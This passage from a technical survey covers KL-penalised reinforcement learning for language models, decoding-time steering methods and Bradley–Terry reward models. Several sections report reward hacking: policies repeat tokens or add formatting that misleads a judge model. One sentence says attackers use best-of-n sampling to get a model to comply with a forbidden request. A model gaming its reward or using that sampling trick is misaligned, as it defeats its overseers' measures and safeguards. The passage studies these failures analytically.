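Another experiment generated molecules as strings of characters, with rewards for valid strings, ease of synthesis and two measures of drug-likeness. The team noticed that the policy could exploit this reward by repeating "N" or writing a long chain of carbon atoms, so they added penalties for both to the reward. The final policy raised the share of valid molecules from 30.3% to 35.8%, but the broader drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Jaques and colleagues explained that simple, carbon-rich molecules score well on the other measures, and that carbon was already highly probable under the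 frozen network. A KL penalty does little to discourage an exploit when its outputs are already probable under the reference model.

### The best policy under the penalty

The penalised objective has an exact solution. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned it briefly, and Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, supplied a proof. Define a distribution π* as

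$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\rho(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

Putting this into the objective cancels ρ and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the best policy. π* multiplies each text's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

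Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change π*, because the normalizer Z cancels it. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. A text that the reference model would never write still has zero probability under π*. A real network can only approximate π*, since it can't represent every distribution over texts, and training may stop well short of π*.

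The penalty complicates REINFORCE in principle, because the quantity that training maximises now depends on the policy's own weights, which would normally add a term to the gradient. Korbak and colleagues showed that this term averages to zero, by the same identity that keeps a baseline from biasing the gradient, so the usual update still works.

### What the penalty does to a bad reward

Suppose a prompt allows only three texts. A dull one has reference probability 0.70 and reward 0, and a good one has probability 0.29 and reward 1. The third is gibberish, which has probability 0.01 but which the scorer wrongly gives a reward of 5. At β = 1, the three weights are 0.70 × 1 = 0.70, 0.29 × e = 0.79 and 0.01 × e⁵ = 1.48. Their sum is 2.97, so gibberish accounts for half of the total.

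| β | Dull | Good | Gibberish | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0 |
| 5 | 64.7% | 32.8% | 2.5% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 53.8% | 36.8% | 9.4% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 23.5% | 26.5% | 49.9% | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 98.7% | 4.48 |

If the gibberish is worth nothing, the true average reward equals the share of good texts. As the penalty weakens, this share rises from 0.29 to 0.37 at β = 2, then falls to 0.01 at β = 0.5, while the measured reward keeps rising, from 0.34 to 4.95. This is a small example of overoptimisation, and a strong enough penalty stops the policy before the damage outweighs the gain.

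The penalty limits how far a policy exploits a bad reward, but it doesn't correct the reward. No value of β pushes the gibberish below its original 1%, because the gibberish has the highest score. If the scorer gave it 0 instead, then even at β = 0.5 the good text would have a share of 75% and the gibberish 0.4%.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that, in experiments with learned rewards, explicit KL penalties increase the learned reward achieved at a given KL distance from the original model, but not the true reward. It adds that, in practice, developers often get similar results by stopping training once the policy reaches a chosen distance.

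### The optimum as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. The formula for the optimal policy π* has the same structure. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, exp(reward/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior.

The match is closest when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a text is inoffensive, the reward is the logarithm of that estimate, and β is 1. The optimal policy is then the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. If the estimate is 0.9 for one text and 0.3 for another, the ratio of the first text's probability to the second's triples.

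Korbak, Perez and Buckley used this reading to argue that the penalty is more than a practical safeguard. Without it, the best possible policy always writes the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and the search is flawless. They argued that a full distribution is useful even to someone who wants only one good translation, because it lets developers measure the model's uncertainty and because the single most probable output is often poor.

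The Bayesian view also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it, such as training the weights or discarding bad samples from a frozen model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on simulating reinforcement learning for black-box agents, restates the proof of the equivalence.

The view had limits, some of which Korbak, Perez and Buckley listed. It did not explain why average reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in RLHF experiments at Anthropic, and it gave little help in choosing β. The reward can also be wrong when it is treated as evidence. In the example above, at β = 1, the scorer's mistake counts as evidence favoring the gibberish over the dull text by about 148 to 1.

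### Matching a distribution directly

If penalised training aims at a target distribution, a developer could choose that target first. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) lets the developer state requirements as averages over all outputs, for instance that every text is about sports and half of them mention a woman. The target is the distribution that meets these requirements with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. A reward that scores each text separately cannot directly express the second requirement, because whether another text should mention a woman depends on how many of the others do.

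When every text must meet a requirement, the target is the reference model restricted to texts that comply. When a feature only has to appear at a certain average rate, the target multiplies the probability of texts with that feature by a constant factor, relative to other texts. For example, only 7.4% of the biographies generated by Khalifa and colleagues' Wikipedia biography model were about women. To reach 50%, each biography of a woman needs a weight of 0.926/0.074, or about 12.5.

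The next step is to train a policy that generates texts with these probabilities. The method samples texts and weights each likelihood update by the ratio of the text's probability under the target to its probability under the model that produced it. Texts that the model produces too rarely get large weights, and those it produces too often get small ones. This minimises KL(π*‖π), which reverses the order of the distributions in the penalised objective. Because this divergence is an average over the target's texts, the policy is penalised heavily for leaving any of them out.

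The policies moved much closer to their targets but did not reach them. The share of biographies about women rose from 7.4% to about 36%. When the target was only scientists, half of them women, 74.7% of the biographies were about scientists and 28.8% were about women.

Khalifa and colleagues also compared their method with Ziegler and colleagues' KL-penalised PPO on 17 tasks that had an ordinary reward of 1 or 0. The penalised policies earned slightly more reward but wrote less varied text and trained less stably. In 10,000 samples from a policy rewarded for very positive text, the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" appeared 4,418 times, and another appeared 3,560 times.

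With a reward of 1 or 0, the formula for π* multiplies the probability of every positive text by the same factor, which leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. One sentence about journalism surely did not make up nearly half of GPT-2's positive texts, so the policy can't have been near the optimum. The lack of variety therefore came from the training procedure rather than the objective.

Korbak and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that distribution matching's updates were as noisy as those of REINFORCE. They borrowed REINFORCE's remedy, which is to subtract a baseline. They used Z, because the average weight over the policy's samples always equals Z. This made training more stable and brought the policies closer to meeting their requirements. They also pointed out that β has no clear meaning by itself, whereas a requirement such as "half of the texts" does.

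### Why reasoning models dropped it

By 2025 many developers were using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), such as 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 32 billion weights this way on about 129,000 problems, using PPO with neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus. Training remained stable, and answers grew longer and more accurate. The largest model beat DeepSeek's comparable R1-Zero model on three benchmarks after a tenth as many training steps. The two models differed in many other ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence about the effect of the penalty.

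A policy can't earn such a simple reward with gibberish unless the gibberish contains the right answer. It can still earn the reward by reaching a correct answer through bad reasoning, so Hu and colleagues went too far in holding that the reward can't be hacked. Even so, there is less reason here for the distrust that motivated Sequence Tutor. The penalty also does more harm, because developers want these policies to learn long chains of reasoning that the reference model rarely writes.

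The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collects more direct evidence. In Open-Reasoner-Zero's ablations, which change one component at a time, the penalty significantly restricted the growth of response length. This is plausible because the divergences of individual tokens add up over a long answer. Skywork-OR1 found that the penalty pulled the policy back until its divergence was close to zero, and scores on a mathematics competition stopped improving. However, Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and still reported substantial gains, so it does not always prevent learning.

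The training method *DAPO* (2025) has no KL term in its objective either, and *UloRL* (2025) followed it in omitting the term for very long outputs. DAPO still limits each step by removing the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% in one update. But that increase is measured from the policy just before the update, so many small steps can still take the model far from the original.

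Another response is to keep a penalty but change its form. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) counters a loss of variety in RLVR with alternatives that include KL(ρ‖π), which averages over the reference model's texts. In the three-text example, a policy that always wrote the good text would be 1.24 nats from the reference model under the usual penalty, but infinitely far from it under KL(ρ‖π), because it would never write the other two texts.

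### Where the penalty still prevents collapse

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the penalty with two kinds of reward on the same school mathematics problems. One reward came from a fixed rule that checked the answer and its format, and the other came from a language model with 1.5 billion weights that judged correctness against the true answer. The table shows true accuracy on test problems.

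| Training | Rule, 0.5B policy | Rule, 1.5B policy | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule as scorer, the penalty reduced the smaller policy's performance by about eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger policy lost nearly all its ability when trained without a penalty but improved by 18 points with one. Unpenalised policies had learned to add unnecessary brackets and formatting tags that misled the judge. The figures for the larger policy come from single runs, but a gap of more than 50 points is hard to attribute to chance. Whether to drop the penalty seems to depend mainly on how easily a policy can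 fool the scorer.

A weak penalty may delay collapse without preventing it. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, rewarded programming models for confidence in their own answers, measured in four ways. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, all four rewards produced early gains and then collapse, while training on actual test results remained stable with no penalty. Adding a penalty with β = 0.005 raised final accuracy slightly for two of the measures (from 13.9% to 14.2% and from 13.3% to 14.1%) and lowered it for a third (from 13.9% to 12.7%). Answers still shrank from about 7,300 tokens to under 1,500. Jin and colleagues did not try a stronger penalty, so their results don't show whether one would have prevented the collapse.

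### Moving the reference model or replacing the penalty

Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. Rawlik and colleagues' original method similarly measured each new policy against the previous one. According to the formula, this should be dangerous, because each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward/β) again. Ten rounds at β = 5 therefore have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.5. In the three-text example, the share of gibberish would rise from 2.5% to 99%.

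Ackermann and colleagues nevertheless found that resets helped in summarisation. For a model with a billion weights, the share of summaries that beat the reference summary rose from 62.2% to 78.1%, as scored by a stronger reward model used in place of human judges. Lowering β without resets did not match this. They propose that long training within each round leads the policy to a flat region, where small changes to its weights barely change the reward, and that learned rewards are more accurate there. If so, the benefit comes from the path that training takes, which a formula for the final optimum can't describe.

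Gradient regularisation, the last row of the table above, aims for flat regions directly. It subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient from the objective and needs no reference model. It did best in all four columns and also beat the KL penalty in RLHF experiments with models of three sizes. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions, but a language model chooses among separate tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour a region that is flat but wrong.

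Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, changed the reward signal. They object that a KL penalty suppresses useful changes along with harmful ones. They assume that the learned reward may be wrong by up to a fixed total amount for each prompt, and look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, the gap between its reward and that of the best policy in hindsight. In practice this adds a bonus to the reward, which leads the policy to spread its probability over several high-scoring answers. Peak quality, measured by a separate reward model, was 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard methods.

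This approach hedges against errors only up to the size the developer allows for. In the three-text example, the gibberish outscores the good text by 4 points. If the developer allows for an error of less than 4 points, gibberish is still the best choice under every reward within that allowance, so the policy with the least regret always writes gibberish.

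## Steering a frozen model while it writes

Decoding-time control can approximate a target distribution such as π* without training the large model's weights. The simplest method, filtering, discards unacceptable texts and samples again. Korbak and colleagues give a Bayesian account in which filtering and more elaborate decoding methods sample from the posterior, while reward training fits a new model to it.

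These methods intervene at different stages. Reranking picks among finished texts without changing how they are generated. Token reweighting changes the next-token probabilities. Activation steering changes the internal activations from which the network computes those probabilities. Most of the experiments used GPT-2 models with at most 1.5 billion weights, so their absolute scores are only of historical interest.

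### Weighted decoding

Weighted decoding gives a bonus or penalty to words with chosen features. Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, used it in a poetry generator that scored each candidate word x as

$$\text{score}(x)=\log\rho(x\mid x_{<t})+\sum_i w_i f_i(x)$$

Here ρ is the frozen model, x_{<t} is the text so far, each f measures a feature of the word, and w is that feature's weight. The features included sentiment, alliteration, word length and repetition, and users changed the weights with sliders. A word the user had asked for got a bonus of 5, enough to outscore a word 148 times as probable.

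Hafez also learned from human ratings without changing the language model. In 62 sessions, users rated a default poem and several adjusted ones from one to five stars, and in 71% of them at least one adjusted poem was rated higher than the default. The team then fitted a curve to the ratings for each of seven weights and moved each default weight towards the peak of its curve. When 29 users compared the old and new defaults, they preferred the new ones 59% of the time, which could easily be chance.

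*What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) showed how narrow the useful range of steering weights can be. The experiment gave rare words a bonus to make a chatbot less bland. When the user mentioned studying law, the unsteered bot replied, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With a weight of 3, it also asked how long the user had been studying. At 7 the reply was "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it was mostly fragments of other languages. The weight at which replies became nonsense varied from one message to the next.

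One cause is that the method scores words one at a time, while many attributes belong to whole sentences. A penalty on question words such as "how" discouraged harmless statements like "I'm learning how to knit", and a bonus for them could produce "Who? When? How?" See and colleagues also trained a model on replies labelled by attribute. Its replies stayed sensible at every level of specificity, although they varied less. But the model hardly learned to control how closely a reply related to the user's message, while weighted decoding controlled this well at moderate weights.

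Holtzman and colleagues (2018) replaced word features with trained discriminators that evaluate each candidate in context. This handles attributes of longer passages, but each discriminator must process every candidate token separately. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *GeDi* that the computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

### PPLM: following a classifier's gradient

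A transformer, such as GPT-2 or its successors, stores activations for each token it has processed and uses them to compute the next one. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered the language model by changing these activations. Their method, PPLM, uses the gradient of an attribute model to make the changes. The attribute model can be a list of topic words, scored by the total probability the language model gives them as the next token, or a one-layer classifier with about a thousand weights per attribute.

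For every token, PPLM does the following:

1. It runs the language model forward and estimates the probability that the text has the attribute.
2. It computes which change in the stored activations would most quickly raise the logarithm of that probability, and shifts them a small step that way. A KL term with a coefficient of 0.01 pulls the next-token distribution back towards the original during the same step.
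3. It repeats the shift, for 3 to 10 steps in all.
4. It runs the model again with the shifted activations, which gives a steered distribution.
5. It blends the steered distribution with the original and samples a token from the result.

The blend is a weighted geometric mean, with the steered distribution written as p̃:

$$p_{\text{blend}}(x)\propto\tilde p(x)^{\gamma}\,\rho(x)^{1-\gamma},\qquad \gamma\approx 0.8\text{ to }0.95$$

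Dathathri and colleagues added the KL term and the blend because steering without them would soon produce "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples" that satisfy the classifier. The blend is a mild safeguard, because at γ = 0.9 a token with steered probability 0.5 and original probability 0.001 still has a weight of 0.27 before rescaling.

The team tested each part of the method on a GPT-2 model with 345 million weights. For reranking, they drew several texts, discarded repetitive ones and kept the one that the attribute model scored highest. Three annotators judged each sample and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

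| Method | On topic | Fluency, topic task | Right sentiment | Fluency, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Shifted activations only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Shifting the activations accounted for nearly all of the control over topic. For sentiment, reranking alone worked as well as shifting alone and didn't reduce fluency. This is probably because reranking can only choose from what the model already writes, and GPT-2 often writes positive or negative text without steering but seldom writes about a particular topic by chance.

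The sentiment task also showed a weakness of automatic fluency measures. Shifting the activations lowered the human fluency rating by three quarters of a point, but the text's perplexity under another language model hardly changed, from 42.1 to 41.8.

Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM with a GPT-2 model that had been trained with Ziegler and colleagues' method to write positive text. In paired comparisons, annotators judged 84.4% of PPLM's samples positive and 13.3% of the trained model's, although an external classifier labelled 77.8% of the trained model's samples positive. Pairing may exaggerate the gap, since annotators might not choose a mildly positive text when the other is strongly positive. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that reward training gave stronger control at the time.

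### GeDi and DExperts: comparing two small models

PPLM is slow because each token requires several forward and backward passes through the large model. GeDi avoids the backward passes by using a small language model as the classifier. Krause and colleagues trained the small model on labelled texts, with the label at the start of each, so that it could predict the next token under either label. Write p₊ for its predictions under the desired label and p₋ for those under the opposite one. If both labels are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the text so far has attribute a:

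$$p(a\mid x_{\le t})=\frac{p_+(x_{\le t})}{p_+(x_{\le t})+p_-(x_{\le t})}$$

GeDi runs a small model once under each label to estimate, for every possible next token, the probability that the text fits the desired attribute. An ordinary classifier would need a separate pass for each of tens of thousands of tokens. GeDi multiplies each token's original probability by the small model's estimate raised to a power above 1, then rescales. It also adjusts for text length and drops some tokens with low estimates.

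GeDi compares two predictions from a small model, which cancels what they have in common, such as the style of the training texts. When a small model trained on film reviews continued the openings of book chapters in a positive tone, annotators thought that 61% of its texts resembled film reviews. When the same model guided GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the figure was 2%. Annotators rated the guided texts 3.65 out of 5 for positivity, against 3.53 for PPLM and 3.18 for unsteered GPT-2 XL. Generation took 0.095 seconds per token with GeDi, 0.060 without steering and 3.116 with PPLM.

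Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two separately trained models, an "expert" on desirable text and an "anti-expert" on undesirable text. They added the difference between the two models' logits to the large model's logits:

$$p(x\mid x_{<t})\propto\rho(x\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{p_+(x\mid x_{<t})}{p_-(x\mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

At α = 2, the value used against toxicity, a token that is three times as likely under the expert as under the anti-expert gets nine times its original weight. Before combining the models, the program removes tokens that are improbable under the large model. The small models can then reorder plausible continuations but can't restore implausible ones, which protects fluency more firmly than PPLM's blend does.

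Liu and colleagues drew 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts (1,000 for PPLM, because it takes more compute) and measured how often an automatic classifier found at least one of the 25 toxic. They measured fluency by perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model, where lower is better.

| Method | Any toxic text in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
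| More training on non-toxic text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

DExperts reduced classifier-measured toxicity the most and raised perplexity about as much as extra training did. Human judges saw a smaller benefit. They chose its text as the less toxic only 10 percentage points more often than GPT-2's, and rated the two equally fluent. The high perplexity that Liu and colleagues measured for GeDi conflicts with Krause and colleagues' own test, in which people rated GeDi's language slightly better than unsteered text. But Krause and colleagues always took the most probable token, while Liu and colleagues sampled.

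The small models needed only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one graphics processor to bring toxicity down to GeDi's level. DExperts also worked on a version of GPT-3 for which OpenAI released only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, reducing the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%. However, running three models made generation take two to three times as long.

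### FUDGE: predicting how the text will end

A word can be a good choice because of where it leads. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, therefore trained a small classifier to read an unfinished text and predict whether the finished one would have the attribute. The training data are simple to make: every opening fragment of a labelled text gets the label of the whole. At each step, FUDGE multiplies each token's original probability by the classifier's prediction:

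$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t},a)\propto\rho(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;p(a\mid x_{\le t})$$

Suppose that only three words can follow "The staff were" and that the attribute is a positive review.

| Next word | Original probability | Chance of a positive review | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rude | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| busy | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| lovely | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

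The products add up to 0.38, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The total is the chance that the frozen model, continuing from this point without steering, writes a positive review. "Busy" becomes more likely although it isn't a positive word, because a review that begins this way can still end up positive.

Yang and Klein tested this foresight on Shakespeare's sonnets. Given the first line of a closing couplet, the program had to write a second line that had the right metre, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. FUDGE used one predictor per requirement and added their log-probabilities. It succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and 0% for both PPLM and unchanged GPT-2. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time, largely because the automatic checker rejected archaic pronunciations and loose rhymes.

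Annotators judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's, and rated the two methods similarly for fluency. FUDGE generated 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours. A simple form of weighted decoding often repeated the topic words, and annotators comparing it with FUDGE rated its fluency 2.50 out of 5 and FUDGE's 4.21.

FUDGE doesn't guarantee the attribute. The predictor can be wrong, and to save time the program considers only the 200 most probable tokens.

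### Why this matches KL-penalised reinforcement learning

FUDGE and reward training with a KL penalty can have exactly the same target. When the reward for a finished text y is log p(a|y) and β is 1, the optimal policy is, as in the example of inoffensive text, the reference model's distribution conditional on the attribute:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\rho(y)\,p(a\mid y)$$

To find its next-token probabilities, add up the probabilities of all finished texts that begin with the same tokens:

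$$\pi^*(x_t\mid x_{<t})\propto\rho(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho(\cdot\mid x_{\le t})}\big[p(a\mid y)\big]=\rho(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;p(a\mid x_{\le t})$$

The last expression is the FUDGE rule. The average runs over the ways the frozen model would finish the text, so the predictor should learn from text that model generates. Yang and Klein did this for the couplet and topic tasks, using 10 million GPT-2 samples. For a translation task, they trained the predictor on human-written formal and informal English, which only approximates the frozen model's own output.

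If every text either has the attribute or lacks it, filtering finished texts also produces this distribution. In the restaurant example, filtering would generate an average of 1/0.38, or about 2.6, reviews for each one it kept. FUDGE doesn't have to discard finished reviews, but it needs a model that can predict well from unfinished text whether the finished text will have the attribute. With either method, the KL divergence of the steered distribution of finished reviews from the original is −log 0.38, or about 0.97 nats.

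The formula also limits how much a mistaken classifier can distort the output. Since p(a|y) can't exceed 1, no text can become more than 2.6 times as probable as before. Gibberish that the frozen model wrote 1% of the time could rise to at most 2.6%. The limit is much looser for rare attributes. If only one text in a hundred has the attribute, gibberish that fools the classifier could make up almost all of the output. Raising the prediction to a power above 1, as GeDi does, loosens the limit further.

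Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, proposed a similar rule for any reward r:

$$\pi(x_t\mid x_{<t})\propto\rho(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,e^{\lambda V(x_{\le t})},\qquad V(x_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho(\cdot\mid x_{\le t})}[r(y)]$$

The value V is the average reward over the frozen model's possible completions of the text, and λ sets the strength of control. Controlled Decoding averages before taking the exponential, while FUDGE averages after. Suppose one next word leads equally often to texts with attribute probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while another always leads to texts with a probability of 0.4. FUDGE gives the two words factors of 0.5 and 0.4. With log p(a|y) as the reward and λ = 1, Controlled Decoding gives them factors of 0.3 and 0.4, so it favors the second word.

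FUDGE's preference is right for the penalised objective on whole texts, because later steps can steer towards the better continuations of the first word. Controlled Decoding instead optimises each token as if the unsteered model would write the rest. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledged that this problem is more restrictive than the one RLHF solves. Their experiments include a variant called CD-FUDGE, but it predicts the reward itself, so experiments with it do not test the original FUDGE.

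### Best-of-n and its KL bound

Best-of-n needs no prediction about unfinished text, because it ranks only complete ones. To see how far this selection moves the output from the reference model, replace each text's reward by its rank u, the share of the model's texts that score lower. If no single text is very probable, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for ordinary samples, while the winner of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is then

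$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. If a model has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when n is small enough that the same text is unlikely to be sampled twice, which is usual for long answers.

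They also proved that the text selected from n samples beats a fresh sample at most n/(n+1) of the time, as judged by the same reward. For n = 16 that is 94%, because the 16 samples and the fresh one are 17 independent draws, each equally likely to be the best. Ties can only lower the figure.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so the size of a scoring error doesn't matter once the bad text ranks first. In the earlier three-text example, where the scorer ranks gibberish first, best-of-16 would return the good text 85% of the time and gibberish 15%, at a divergence of 1.29 nats. The KL-penalised optimum at β = 1 had a larger divergence, 1.67 nats, and produced gibberish half the time. But best-of-n also overoptimises if n is large enough. With 100 draws, it would return gibberish 63% of the time.

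Mudgal and colleagues found that best-of-n gained more reward per nat than PPO with a KL penalty, in line with earlier experiments. Its disadvantage is that a program must finish all n texts before it can show any of them. They therefore tried choosing between short blocks instead of whole texts. The model writes several continuations of, say, 32 tokens, and the program keeps the one with the highest learned value and repeats the process from there.

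When the reward was the length of the reply, choosing among 6 blocks at a time matched best-of-50. With a reward model for helpful and harmless replies, the method clearly beat PPO and token-by-token control in comparisons scored by a larger language model, but it did not match best-of-n. Even on finished replies, the learned value agreed with human preferences on only 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model. Shorter blocks made the results worse.

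### Why products train the weights, and what remains

Cost is a more plausible reason than better steering for why weight training displaced decoding-time control, since these comparisons don't suggest that it steered better. A company that serves millions of users pays for training once but for decoding on every request. A fine-tuned model runs as fast as the original, whereas in these experiments GeDi took 1.6 times as long per token, DExperts two to three times and PPLM about 52 times. Best-of-16 takes 16 times the computation, even if the drafts run in parallel.

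Token reweighting also complicates the serving system because it requires extra models alongside the main one, and GeDi and FUDGE need models that divide text into the same tokens. Customers who reach a model over the internet may not see its token probabilities. Finally, models trained to follow instructions made token reweighting unnecessary for many of its original uses. A user who wants a formal translation can now ask for one instead of using a formality classifier.

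Developers can also train a model on the output of a steered one. *To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021) describes an early example, SelfGAN, in which a discriminator helped choose a generator's words and the generator then trained on the resulting texts as if people had written them. This moved most of the computation into training, which took 26 hours on news summaries instead of 2. In 2023, Meta similarly fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-n selections, and later researchers have trained models to imitate best-of-n directly.

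Reranking has survived best. The 2025 conference version of Beirami and colleagues' paper describes best-of-n as simple, popular and a strong baseline for test-time compute, which means using more computation on each answer. Attackers also use best-of-n, trying many variations of a forbidden request until the model complies with one.

Reward-guided search extends the same idea to unfinished answers. Beirami and colleagues report that blockwise selection generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with a tenth as many samples. The reward can also be changed during decoding, whereas a policy trained on the original reward would need retraining. When Mudgal and colleagues noticed that selecting for helpfulness made replies longer, they removed the extra length by adding a length penalty during decoding, which made the replies somewhat less helpful. Their value network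 also worked on other models in the same family without new training. Combining it with a preference-trained model reduced the number of blocks needed for a similar result from 32 to 8.

Logit arithmetic is common where a rule is exact. Software that must return data in a fixed format such as JSON can assign zero probability to every token that would break the format, which amounts to weighted decoding with a weight of minus infinity. The DExperts formula can also substitute for fine-tuning a large model. Fine-tuning a small model and adding the resulting change in its logits to those of the large one takes less compute.

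Activation steering is still mainly a research tool, and it usually doesn't use gradients as PPLM did. Researchers record a model's activations on two contrasting sets of texts, take the average difference, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. This adds almost no computation per token and helps them test what a direction inside the network represents. The multiple has to stay moderate, as the weights did in See and colleagues' chatbot, because too large a multiple makes the text incoherent.

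## Rewards learned from human judgements

Reward training and decoding-time control both need a scorer. Most of the scorers described so far were formulas or classifiers of a single attribute. A reward model instead predicts people's judgements of texts, so researchers can train for qualities that people recognise but can't easily define, such as how good a summary is. The judgements cost money, and the result depends on what the judges look for and how carefully they work.

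### Ratings, comparisons, corrections and implicit signals

In a rating, a person gives one text a score, such as three stars out of five. In a comparison, they pick the best of two or more texts written for the same prompt. In a correction, they edit the text or write what the model should have written. An implicit signal is something people do for their own reasons, such as clicking on a product or staying in a conversation, that a researcher later treats as a sign of approval.

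Corrections carry the most information but take the longest to give. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* that a bilingual person can rate a translation much faster than produce one. But people use rating scales differently, so one person's three may be another's four. Comparisons avoid that problem, though a choice between two bad texts doesn't show that both were bad. Implicit signals are plentiful and take almost no effort to collect, but they are hard to interpret.

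*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) counts all of these as feedback that RLHF can use. An older term, preference-based reinforcement learning, referred mainly to learning from comparisons and rankings.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each text, and a comparison gives only a winner. The usual way to get from one to the other is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each text has a hidden score r and that people prefer text A to text B with probability

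$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

Suppose people prefer summary A to summary B 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's score must exceed B's by log 3, or about 1.10. If people also prefer B to a third summary, C, 75% of the time, then A's score is about 2.20 above C's. The model therefore predicts that people would prefer A to C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

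In a reward model, a neural network computes the score from the prompt and the text, so it can also score texts that nobody has judged. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to each human choice. If A scores 1.10 above B, the loss is 0.29 when a person picks A and 1.39 when a person picks B. Each choice raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability of the opposite choice, which is 0.25 when A wins and 0.75 when B wins. If A wins three times in four, these changes cancel and the scores stay the same.

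Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so comparisons can't show whether a text is good in absolute terms. They also don't determine how the scores for one prompt compare with those for another. This does no harm under a KL penalty, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A more serious limitation is that a single score per text can't represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

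### TAMER and learned rewards for games

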